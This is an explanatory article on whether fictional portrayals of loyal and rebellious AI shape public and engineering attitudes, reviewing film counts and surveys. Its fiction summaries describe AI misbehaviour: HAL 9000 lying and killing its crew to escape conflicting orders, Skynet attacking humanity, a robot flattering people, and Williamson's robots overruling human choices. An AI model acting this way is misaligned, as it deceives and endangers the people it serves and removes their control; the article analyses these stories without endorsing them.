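# Do fictional loyal and rebellious machines shape how engineers and the public see real AI?

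## What are the two pictures of AI in fiction, and what would it mean for them to shape attitudes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in fiction long before engineers tried to build it, and many of the stories are about whether people keep control of the machine. In the loyal-tool portrayal, the AI serves its users and stays under their control, like the talking ship's computer in the television series *Star Trek*. In the rebellious-agent portrayal, the AI pursues its own ends against its makers. The usual example is Skynet, the military computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Scholars, scientific academies and engineers have claimed that these portrayals affect what engineers try to build, what governments fund or forbid, and whether the public will rely on the result. The claim is plausible but hard to test, partly because it combines separate claims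 about engineers, governments and the public.

### From golden servants to *Her*

Both pictures are old. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, golden maidens with minds and voices serve the smith-god Hephaestus. The rebellion plot owes most to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), although the novel's creature is flesh, not machinery, and turns on its maker only after he runs away from it. Hollywood adaptations left out most of this neglect.

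The Czech writer Karel Čapek set the rebellion story in a factory in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for "Rossum's Universal Robots". The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and blood, but workers assemble them like cars, and the managers who sell them regard them as appliances. The robots revolt and kill every human being except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. In the last act two robots fall in love, and the builder entrusts the world to them. Čapek considered the play partly a comedy with a hopeful ending and was annoyed when critics took it for a gloomy, updated *Frankenstein*, which suggests that the simple version of the rebellion story comes partly from its audience.

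By 1940 Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) reprints his account of setting out to write about "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Asimov called the fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex" and thought it unreasonable. He pointed out that people put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, and he saw a robot as another artifact that needs a safety feature.

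His safety feature was the Three Laws of Robotics, which he worked out with the editor John W. Campbell and first stated in print in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they would break the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Because the laws are ranked, a robot must refuse an order to kill someone but must generally obey its owner's order to dismantle itself.

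Asimov's robots seldom rebel, but things still go wrong. In one story, which Clarke retells, someone tells a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than any human, bends the bar and wrecks the controls of an experiment. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. Asimov welcomed such ambiguity because it kept giving him plots. Another writer, Eando Binder, began a series about a robot named Adam Link in 1939, according to Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022). The first story in the series was called "I, Robot", a title that Asimov's publisher later reused against Asimov's wishes. *Perfect Servants*, by the critic William Stoddard (2006), credits Asimov with almost entirely displacing the older plot of the robot that destroys its creators. That may be true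 of mid-century magazines, but it is hard to reconcile with films.

HAL 9000, one of the most famous AIs on film, fits neither picture well. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL runs the spacecraft and starts as a trusted member of the crew. Then it reports an antenna fault that does not seem to exist. The two astronauts discuss disconnecting it where they think it cannot hear, but HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship and cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation, and the surviving astronaut disconnects it. The film leaves HAL's motive open. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL has conflicting instructions to relay information accurately and to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and killing the crew would remove the need to lie. On that reading, HAL is a loyal tool with conflicting orders. A present-day researcher might call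 this misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on aims its developers or users did not intend.

Other works also mix the loyal and rebellious pictures. *Star Trek* itself has a 1968 episode in which the crew races to disable a rogue computer that has taken total control of their ship. In the later *Terminator* films, the human resistance reprograms some of the killer machines as bodyguards. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1948), robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm do so so thoroughly that they no longer let anyone do anything risky. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the operating system he bought, who never attacks anyone but outgrows him and leaves.

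This matters for the evidence because a researcher who classifies *2001* as "rebellious" is making a judgment that viewers may not share. One viewer may conclude that computers are treacherous, and another that mission planners should not give contradictory orders. A third may want to build a machine that can hold a conversation as HAL does.

### The claim of influence

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, backed the idea that such stories have consequences. Its report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* grew out of four workshops it ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at the University of Cambridge. More than 150 people took part between May 2017 and May 2018, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. Their central claim was that fictional and factual stories about AI together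 form a "narrative ecosystem" that influences how AI is researched, regulated and received by the public.

They worried about the contrast between utopian and dystopian extremes. This overlaps with the contrast between loyal and rebellious machines but is not the same, since a perfectly obedient machine can still put people out of work. Still, an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which one speaker presented, found that control and its loss were a recurring motif in films about AI, and members of the public had raised the same theme in the Society's earlier discussions of machine learning.

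The Royal Society feared damage from both extremes. Hopeful stories raise expectations that the technology cannot yet meet. Research money then flows disproportionately into the fields those stories make prominent, leaving others short of funds, and public confidence can fall when the results disappoint. The precedent was nuclear power, where Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1954. People were still citing this as an inflated claim decades later.

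According to the same account, frightening stories shift public debate towards humanoid killers and away from duller problems that already exist, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. They may also put people off helpful technology. Lawmakers may absorb the stories themselves or respond to voters who have. False fear can then lead to rules that stifle innovation, or to time wasted on unnecessary regulation. False hope can lead a government to leave a sector unregulated when it should have intervened.

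Some workshop participants thought fear could be useful. They said that dread of nuclear disaster had helped make safety part of nuclear engineers' working culture. The Royal Society wanted a wider range of stories about AI, but thought that policing them was neither achievable nor desirable.

The people who made this case had little evidence that *fiction* has these effects, and they were fairly open about that. They said they had not reviewed the literature systematically. Their historical precedents (nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change) mostly concern factual narratives, such as promises by officials and warnings by campaigners, so applying them to films and novels is an inference. They had some qualitative research that pointed to a significant influence of science fiction on AI researchers, but they listed a large quantitative survey of that influence as work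 still to be done. Their views are best read as hypotheses from well-placed people. They also assumed that the public, knowing little of the science, forms its expectations from personal experience of existing applications and from prevalent stories. In 2018 that experience was mostly of voice assistants and recommendations. Since then a great many people have held long conversations with an AI system, so personal experience now competes more strongly with the stories.

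### Separate paths, separate attitudes

The claim that stories shape AI covers at least three causal paths, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Fiction might change what the public believes or feels about AI. It might draw people into engineering or give engineers an idea of what to build. It might also influence funders and lawmakers, either directly or because they expect it to influence the public. A single engineer with an unusual imagination could make the effect on engineering important even if the effect on the public were negligible. Films could also terrify the public without leading to any change in the law.

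Engineers and researchers also influence fiction. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Kubrick on the set of *2001*, and the film-makers consulted the computer company IBM. So when an engineer wants to build a machine like HAL, the idea may have come from the film, or the film may have taken it from engineers.

The word "attitude" also covers several different things. A person can fear what AI may become and still support research on it, or rely on a translation program every day and distrust the company that sells it. Trust here means willingness to rely on a system, or on those who run it, when a failure would do harm. Letting a robot drive one's children to school would be strong evidence of trust, whereas saying that robots seem nice is weak evidence because the speaker risks nothing.

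Studies measure different attitudes to AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, separately measures concern about AI applications, support for AI's future development and the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks. It also discusses earlier work by Yang and colleagues (2023) on trust in scientists and technology companies to develop AI responsibly. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, separates trust in AI from willingness to adopt it. *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public, set out to measure how far people subscribe to utopian and dystopian narratives about AI. Someone may find a dystopia believable and still use AI. If one study finds that science-fiction fans are more worried about AI and another finds that they are keener to use it, the two results need not conflict.

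More trust is not always better. The press release for the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) presented more varied portrayals as a way to secure public confidence in the technology's potential. That is a promoter's goal as much as an educator's. The more defensible goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a system is at the task at hand. People who trust a system too little forgo something useful, while those who trust it too much rely on it more than its reliability warrants. A frightening film therefore helps viewers if it stops them from over-relying on AI.

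### How a story could change a mind, and how anyone would know

Researchers on media effects offer several mechanisms, of which cultivation is the slowest. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed this theory for television. It holds that long exposure to a kind of media gradually moves beliefs towards what that media shows. Applied to AI, it predicts that people who have watched decades of robot uprisings will think an uprising is more likely than other people do. The effect depends on fairly consistent portrayals, because a viewer who sees as many helpful robots as murderous ones is not pushed towards either view.

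Narrative transportation means being so absorbed in a story that the world outside recedes. In theory, an absorbed reader argues back less, so the story's message persuades more. One story can be enough, and the effect should depend on how absorbed people are rather than how many hours of fiction they take in. If two people watch *Her*, the more absorbed one should change more.

Framing and priming do not need a plot. Framing means presenting a subject so that one aspect of it stands out. A newspaper can report a new diagnostic program as progress for patients or as a danger to them without altering a fact. The Royal Society observed that many British news outlets illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator, which puts a fictional frame around factual reporting. Priming means bringing an idea to mind just before a question, to see whether the answer changes. If people see a red camera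 eye just before being asked whether they would let a computer fly their plane, some may hesitate who otherwise would not. The hesitation may fade within hours, in which case the picture has changed an answer but not a belief. An experimenter who measures attitudes only right after a film clip cannot easily tell aVbrief effect like this from a lasting change in belief. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help.

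Most of the available evidence is correlational. Researchers ask people what they watch and what they think of AI, then check whether the answers are related. If heavy viewers of science fiction turn out to be more comfortable with AI, the films may have made them so. Or people who already liked machines may have chosen to watch films about them, which is called a selection effect. A third factor can produce the same pattern, for instance if young men both watch more science fiction and worry less about technology. Researchers can adjust for factors such as age and sex, but only if they thought to measure them.

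A randomised experiment removes this problem, because chance rather than taste decides who watches a robot uprising and who watches a nature film. If the groups' attitudes then differ by more than chance would explain, the film caused the difference. But the experiment shows only how one clip affected one group over a short time. Most people in the control group have also heard of the Terminator, so the experiment measures the effect of one more story on people who already know dozens. Finding no effect would not rule out that the earlier stories shaped their attitudes.

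There are few experiments on engineers and lawmakers, so researchers turn to interviews and personal testimony. An interviewer can find out how people use a story, for example as a goal, a warning or a shorthand among colleagues, which a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal. But people can't reliably report what they would have done without the story, and their memories may be wrong. Clarke quotes a source according to which Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, attributed his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager. The book came out in 1950, when Engelberger was about 25, so the anecdote can't be right as told. He may well have read the separate stories in magazines during the 1940s, and the influence may be real. Even an accurate account from him would leave out the teenagers who read the same stories and didn't go into robotics.

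Counting portrayals is the most limited kind of evidence, because a tally of loyal and rebellious machines across a few hundred films shows what the films portrayed, but not who watched them or how they affected viewers. Cultivation theory still depends on such tallies. If rebellious machines have not been common on screen, the theory gives no reason to expect viewers to fear them.

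## How often does fiction show AI as loyal, and how often as rebellious?

Many people who write about AI in fiction assume that the machines are usually hostile. EIDR's *Artificial intelligence an often cautionary tale*, a list of 175 titles from a film registry, mentions a few good machines but describes helpful AIs as rare. AI researchers repeat the idea too. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) write in *Position*, a paper against exaggerated claims about machine intelligence, that media portrayals have tended towards robots that threaten mankind. Nobody seems to have polled audiences on what share of fictional AIs they think is hostile, so remarks like these are the best guide to what people believe.

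Several people have counted portrayals of AI in fiction, and none found helpful machines to be rare. But their results differ considerably, and most of the counts measure something slightly different from loyalty or rebellion.

### Counting films

The largest count is *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from Stat Significant, a newsletter that applies statistics to popular culture. Its author trained a model to identify AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify them as friend or foe. About half were villains. That share has stayed constant for seventy years, although AI characters have become much more common and now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films.

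The sample is too large for anyone to have hand-picked the films to make a point. But the model used summaries, which usually mention a machine only if it affects the plot. They may leave out a ship's computer that answers questions and causes no trouble, so the method probably misses some loyal tools.

A human coder working alone, the designer Christopher Noessel, got a fairly similar answer for Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018). He rated films and television series from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive), and the average was slightly below zero. The ratings started very low with Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), jumped in the 1950s because of friendly robots such as Robby in *Forbidden Planet*, and trended upward over the ninety years as a whole.

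Noessel admits that his scale is crude. He gives *Star Trek: The Next Generation* +2 for the helpful android Data, ignoring Data's malevolent twin, Lore. He gives the *Transformers* series 0 because its good and bad robots cancel out. An average near zero could therefore mean either that most stories are neutral or that devoted servants and killers are about equally common.

Andrew Maynard, who writes about technology and the future, couldn't find a direct count of how often films tie AI to dystopia, so he made one. *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Future of Being Human, 2026) covers 169 films from 1927 to 2026, in 21 languages and from 31 countries, all with AI central to the plot. He linked 32% of them to dystopian futures. Another 22% showed what he calls continuation, where life goes on much as it does now but with AI in it, and 12% showed protopia, meaning gradual improvement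 without a final perfect state. The other third fell into five smaller categories. The dystopian share has declined since 1927, and American films were less dystopian than British or Japanese ones.

Maynard warns readers not to rely too heavily on these figures. He built the collection with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, which he describes as a "not-always-reliable research assistant". He directed and checked the work at every step, but says it is not yet of publication quality and that someone else might classify the films differently.

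Maynard defines dystopia as a future in which people suffer in a degraded world. He counts futures in which machines defeat humanity or wipe it out separately, as "supersession". The 32% therefore excludes some of what most viewers would call a robot apocalypse. The share of films with a dangerous AI is probably higher, even after allowing for dystopias in which the AI is helpful.

### Counting characters

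Fictional AIs look friendlier when researchers count characters. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) examined 134 science-fiction films and found 108 distinct robots. Of the 59 in a servant or assistant role, 49 showed considerable loyalty to their owners and ten betrayed them. The researchers, roboticists at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, did the tagging themselves. They chose films mainly for their current popularity and required a viewer score above 5 out of ten on the Internet Movie Database, a threshold that removes little besides the worst films. About a third of the films came from the latest five years, and nearly all were in English.

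The ratio of five loyal servants to every disloyal one applies only to robots with a servant's job. It leaves out the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin of *Terminator 2*, which counts as a soldier. Saffari and colleagues also have a category of "freedmen", who start out as servants and leave that role during the story. If the 59 exclude them, the ratio is partly circular, because it leaves out some of the robots that stopped serving. Samantha from *Her*, however, counts as a servant even though she leaves the man who bought her.

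A smaller study, published by Oliveira and Yadollahi in 2023, found a more even split. It covered 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. The robots tended to be either remarkably sociable or violent and destructive, and the sociable ones were slightly more common. Including only social robots probably biases the sample towards friendly machines, since it excludes disembodied military computers.

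These counts concern the screen, where a villain is especially useful. The main attempt to include books is *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022). It covers 115 fictional AIs from works dated 1912 to 2019, collected with seven experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (six critics and one writer). Novels supplied 93 of the AIs and films only seven. Nearly all the works came from Japan (55) or the United States (52).

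Two experts then scored the AIs on a five-point scale for traits such as friendliness, consciousness, ability to learn and human shape. Their scores agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). A statistical procedure grouped AIs with similar scores into four clusters, which the researchers named.

| Cluster | Number of AIs | Examples | Average friendliness (0 to 1) |
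|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy, several of Asimov's robots | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000, the combat aircraft Yukikaze | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |

Osawa and colleagues did not sort the 115 into tools and agents, so the split depends on what counts as a tool. If a tool is a machine without a mind, only the 18 in the Machine cluster qualify, leaving 97 agents. Those 18 have an average consciousness score of 0.08, while every other cluster averages above 0.8. But the Buddies are mostly vehicles and other equipment built for a particular job. Counting them as tools too gives 44 tools and 71 agents.

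Neither split separates loyal machines from rebellious ones. The mindless machines have no wish to rebel, but they often damage society because they are inflexible. Some Buddies go out of control because their orders put them in a dilemma, as HAL's do in Clarke's novel. The conscious, humanlike AIs have the highest average friendliness, although they ought to be the most likely to rebel. Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity, is grouped with helpful building managers in a cluster whose friendliness averages 0.82, because the cluster's members are mainly alike in being networked, using language and tending to run facilities.

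Across all 115 AIs, average friendliness is about 0.73, well above the middle of the scale. This doesn't mean that most AIs in print are friendly, because the experts looked for variety and chose the original where several AIs were alike. Imitations of Skynet, for example, would not have been counted separately. The collection does show that writers have imagined far more than servants and rebels. Many of the Infrastructure AIs, none of which predates 1970, are closer to a public utility than to either.

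### Why the counts disagree

The number of loyal and rebellious AIs in fiction can depend on whether one counts films or characters. A list of film AIs on a University of Edinburgh website describes HAL as malevolent in *2001* and as a helpful, tragic hero in the 1984 sequel, in which it sacrifices itself. Someone counting films would record one hostile AI and one friendly one, while someone counting characters would have to put HAL in a single category or add one for characters who change.

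Franchises also complicate the counting. Saffari and colleagues count each robot once, however many films it appears in, so the T-800 gets one entry even though it hunts people in the original *Terminator* film and protects them in later ones. The series still accounts for six of their 108 robots because it keeps introducing new models.

Franchises affect the results even more when researchers count words. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched IMDb for films about robots and AI and collected synopses of 113 of them, 565 pages in all. Software then grouped passages that used similar vocabulary. The researchers named one group "antagonist", which made up 27% of the classified passages, and another "support", which made up 22%.

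The two percentages are weak evidence about how AI behaves in films generally. They are shares of text rather than of films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more. The *Terminator* films weigh heavily in the antagonist group and *Star Wars* in the support group. The typical words of the support group include "ship", "rebel" and "falcon", and those of the antagonist group include "door", "shoot" and "truck". These words describe space battles and car chases, and the researchers themselves interpreted them as signs of loyalty or hostility. The keyword search also brought in *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing.

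Classifying a film's AI is also different from classifying its outcome. If an AI tries to kill everyone, but the hero destroys it and life returns to normal, Stat Significant's model would probably record a villain, while Maynard might record a continuation, and both would be right. Maynard rated how each film portrays its AI separately from the future it shows, and he found dangerous AIs in futures otherwise much like the present.

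Finally, all these counts give an obscure film the same weight as a blockbuster, or nearly the same. Maynard points out that a Hollywood hit will probably influence society far more than a small independent film, but he leaves that analysis for later. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) examines nine films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each and links the dystopian live-action classics to pessimism about technology. This fits the idea that the best-known films are darker than the rest, but nine films chosen as illustrations can't establish a proportion. Oliveira and Yadollahi, who also studied popular films, found sociable robots slightly ahead.

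### How often a portrayal occurs and how well people remember it

Hostile AIs could be a minority in fiction and still make up most of what audiences see, if their films are more popular. Suppose three films have a hostile AI and seven have a friendly one. If ten million people see each film with a hostile AI and one million see each of the others, that makes 30 million hostile viewings and 7 million friendly ones. About 80% of the viewings are then hostile. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

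Memory can also make rebellious machines seem more common in fiction than they are. People often judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Rebellious machines are easy to recall because they drive the plot. Noessel notes that an AI villain is convenient for a film studio because hating it condemns no nation or ideology, whereas a benevolent superintelligence leaves the writer with little to tell because everything works. A loyal computer tends to stay in the background, so someone may hear the *Star Trek* computer answer hundreds of questions and never think of the series as a story about AI.

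Researchers also interviewed some people who felt the influence of *The Terminator* without having seen it. Stat Significant ranked AI films by how many times other Wikipedia pages refer to them. The top films were mostly science fiction from the 1970s and 1980s and modern franchises such as Marvel's, but the older *2001* also ranked high. These references reflect what Wikipedia's editors find worth mentioning, which is only a rough measure of what the public remembers.

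Experts can also focus on stories of rebellion. Altmeyer and colleagues cite the review by Saffari and colleagues, but the only film plot they take from it is the one in which people treat self-aware robots as inferior and the robots come to threaten humanity, and they don't mention the 49 loyal servants.

But R2-D2 and C-3PO, the helpful robots of *Star Wars*, are about as well known as any machine on film. People may think of them as "robots" and of Skynet as "AI", in which case the word used in a survey question would affect which examples come to mind. Noessel also tested whether it matters which films a viewer knows. He compared the average tone of his whole collection with that of the previous 35 years only. After the *Matrix* and *Terminator* sequels of 2003, the recent films looked darker, but the gap was never large and had almost vanished by 2017. Because he gave every title equal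 weight, his comparison can't rule out an effect of fame.

A simple version of cultivation theory, in which total hours of viewing shape beliefs, is therefore hard to apply to AI. If roughly a third to a half of AI films show hostile machines, the portrayals are too mixed for total hours of science fiction to push viewers strongly towards fear. Someone who has mostly watched *Terminator* films could still be pushed that way. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to ask people which films they have seen, which AIs they can name, and how many fictional AIs they think are hostile.

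## Do people who watch more science fiction trust AI less?

Surveys of science-fiction viewers have produced mixed results. One American survey linked heavier viewing to slightly more fear of AI, and another linked it to more support for developing AI. Most of the surveys recorded how much science fiction people watch but not which films, and they measured fear, support or expectations rather than trust.

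### Slightly more fear

The main evidence that viewers are more afraid comes from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, an annual poll. In May 2015, a nationally representative sample of 1,541 US adults rated, from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), their fear of robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing people in the workforce, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. People answered the four questions so similarly that the researchers combined them into one score. The average was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid", and about 26% of people scored high enough to count as fearful.

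People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone whose viewing was well above average (by one standard deviation) would be expected to score about 0.05 points higher on the four-point scale. The difference between women and men was 0.14 points, and the researchers called even that kind of difference small. Viewing still predicted fear after they adjusted for age, sex, education, income and employment, but it explained only another 0.4% of the variation.

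The question about viewing was also broad, covering science fiction, fantasy, superhero, vampire and zombie films and programmes. A vampire fan who had never seen a robot film would therefore count as heavily exposed. This could have hidden a stronger link with robot films. It could also have created a link that has little to do with robots, if people who like frightening films differ in how readily they report fear.

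Fear of AI correlated much more strongly with fear of drones (0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23). Films like *The Terminator* are unlikely to explain a fear of loneliness. Some people probably report more fear of most things, and the analysis of viewing did not adjust for that.

### More support, until researchers adjust for who is watching

By contrast, University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reported that 67% of people who frequently watched science fiction thought more should be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. The survey was nationally representative of the US and took place in March 2020. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively. The result is less surprising if the portrayals are as mixed as the counts suggest.

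The same survey found a gap of the same size, 63% to 51%, between people who used a voice assistant such as Siri and people who didn't. Brewer thought the assistants might be helping AI gain acceptance, but both this gap and the one for films could be selection effects.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the survey more closely. They combined three questions, on developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, into a support score from 0 to 4. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction on a four-step scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. After adjusting for factors such as education, politics, religion and reliance on technology, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support, or about 0.12 points between the lightest and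 heaviest viewers. This association was not statistically significant. The press release used a single question and the paper used a combined score, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but most of the original gap seems to come from differences in who watches science fiction.

The estimate of 0.12 points could also be too low, because Brewer and colleagues controlled for how often people followed technology news and talked about new technology. If a film makes someone curious about AI, and they start reading news about it and come to like AI, this adjustment would leave out that part of the film's effect.

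Researchers for this survey interviewed 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again in September and October. How often people watched science fiction in March did not predict how their attitudes had changed by the autumn. The estimated change was 0.02 points per step in viewing frequency. For near-daily viewers, relative to people who rarely watched, the margin of error allows for anything from a fall of about 0.12 points to a rise of about 0.24. By comparison, following technology news nearly every day was associated with a rise of 0.30 points.

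This is decent evidence against a large effect over six months, but cultivation is supposed to work over years. Someone who has watched science fiction since childhood may have formed an attitude long before March 2020, in which case another six months of viewing would add little.

Brewer and colleagues did find a link between science-fiction viewing and support for AI among people who regularly followed technology news. In this group, their model predicted a support score of 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who rarely watched the genre. The two scores were nearly equal among people who seldom followed such news. The researchers had predicted this pattern because news coverage of AI at the time was mostly favourable, which might have led fans to take friendly fictional machines more seriously than hostile ones.

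Fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who rarely did. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps the menacing films are the ones people like to talk about. But this explanation came after the result, and it's a bit odd that reading and talking about technology would push fans in opposite directions, since many presumably do both. All the combinations together explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes, so they don't support strong conclusions.

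The survey also asked people what first came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet (35 people), while five mentioned *Star Trek*. Heavier viewers were more likely to give a fictional example, but not significantly more likely to describe AI as dangerous or as a source of progress. People who gave a fictional example supported AI about as much as everyone else, so fiction seems to have given people examples of AI without determining their opinion of it.

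### People who find the films realistic

Whether people find science fiction realistic may matter more than how much of it they watch. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. They asked whether entertainment media portray AI realistically, and compared people who said yes with people who said no.

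The clearest difference was in views about relationships. Among those who gave a definite answer to both questions, 42% of people who found on-screen AI realistic thought they could feel affection for an AI, compared with 15% of people who found it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as nearly four times more likely to think so, but that is an odds ratio, and 42% is a little under three times 15%.

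The result about robot uprisings is much weaker. Of the people who found screen AI realistic, 24% thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who found it unrealistic. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.005), but a standard chi-square test on the four published counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance could easily explain it. The original test probably also included the many people who neither agreed nor disagreed that screen AI is realistic.

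Leaving out the undecided, 83% of people who found the films realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. People who found the films realistic were also less likely to say that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance. We would not expect these results if taking films seriously made people distrust AI.

It is also unclear whether films such as *Her* convince people that machines can love, or whether people who already think so find the films realistic. Nader and colleagues also asked where people got their information about AI. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to expect an AI takeover.

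Their survey is one of the few that asked about particular films. Respondents disagreed about the *Terminator* films: 35% said they portray AI negatively, 16% said positively and 40% said both. When asked to choose from a list of images they associated with AI, more people picked helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527).

### Fears that resemble films

Many people have fears about AI that sound like film plots, but the resemblance doesn't by itself show that the fears came from films. *Scary Robots* surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about eight short scenarios, four meant as hopes and four as fears. One fear was that computers might become more powerful than people. Among respondents who had heard of AI, 44% had come across this idea, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely to come true.

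Even some of the hopes worried people. More respondents were concerned (30%) than excited (11%) about AI as a perfect friend who is always there to listen. Only the scenarios in which AI makes daily life easier or extends life caused more excitement than concern.

But the survey asked whether people had heard of each scenario "in the media or in conversation", which covers newspapers and friends as well as films. It didn't ask how much fiction they watched or read. When people described AI in their own words, 14 of 622 mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, possibly because its title was the phrase in the question.

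Differences between men and women count slightly against the idea that uprising stories cause fear. In Britain, more men (48%) than women (39%) had heard of the uprising scenario, so if hearing it made people afraid, we would expect men to be more afraid. But in the American surveys, women were more afraid of AI and less supportive of it. This evidence is weak because the surveys come from different countries and men and women differ in many other ways.

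The British answers also suggest reasons for unease that have nothing to do with films. About 62% of people felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some said companies and politicians wouldn't listen to them.

Ipsos interviewed 1,008 people in May 2023 for a Polish survey, SWPS University's *Visions of AI in Popular Culture*. The most common concerns were that AI could take human form (48%) or become independent of humans (47%). Chatbots don't have bodies, so the first concern may well come partly from films. But here too, the published results don't compare people who watch such films with people who don't.

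### How liking technology could create a link, or hide one

Watching science fiction and supporting AI can be correlated even if films have no effect on that support. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are enthusiastic about technology. Of the 500 enthusiasts, 200 often watch science fiction, compared with 100 of the other 500. Among both frequent and infrequent viewers, 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of the others support AI.

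| Invented group | Frequent viewers | Of these, support AI | Other people | Of these, support AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 200 | 160 (80%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Everyone else | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Total | 300 | 200 (67%) | 700 | 400 (57%) |

In the example, frequent viewers are ten percentage points more supportive overall, close to the real gap of twelve points in the Delaware survey, even though no film has changed anyone's mind. Frequent viewers are more supportive because two thirds of them are enthusiasts, compared with fewer than half of the other people. A researcher who compared enthusiasts only with other enthusiasts would find no gap.

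Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose the films frighten people and lower support for AI by ten percentage points among both the enthusiasts and the other frequent viewers. Then 140 of the 200 enthusiasts and 30 of the 100 others support AI, for a total of 170 out of 300, or 57%, the same as among people who rarely watch. The researcher would find no correlation and might conclude that the films are harmless, even though the films had turned 30 people against AI.

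So neither the positive gap in the press release nor a correlation near zero is enough to show what films do. Brewer and colleagues didn't measure enthusiasm directly, but they did measure reliance on technology and interest in technology news, which are reasonable substitutes. The gap shrank when they adjusted for these and other differences, which fits the example well. Their second round of interviews also helps with the possibility that attitudes had shaped viewing, because they could take account of what each person thought at the start. But something else, such as a growing interest in gadgets, could still have led people both to watch science fiction and to warm to AI over the summer.

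### Surveys since ChatGPT

The Chapman survey, *Scary Robots* and both American surveys from 2020 predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Their correlations can't show whether using a chatbot has since corrected any false ideas about AI that respondents got from films, or made those films more believable because the chatbot talks like a film character.

Newer surveys that measure viewing tend to find that science fiction fans are more supportive, but they cover narrower or stranger topics than AI in general. *The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025) found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more supportive of AI in agriculture, as were people who followed technology news closely. Few people are likely to have formed strong views on farm software from science fiction films, so a general liking for technology seems a more natural explanation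 than the content of particular films.

In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 US adults about two technologies that don't exist: uploading a human mind to a computer, and altering other planets so that people can live on them. Science fiction viewing was much more strongly associated with views of these technologies than with views of AI. After adjustment for science news and demographic differences, each of the three steps up in viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale, so near-daily viewers scored almost a full point higher than people who rarely watched. The increase for altering planets was 0.16 points per step. Frequent viewers were more supportive of mind uploading even though the television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned and tortured as well as happy.

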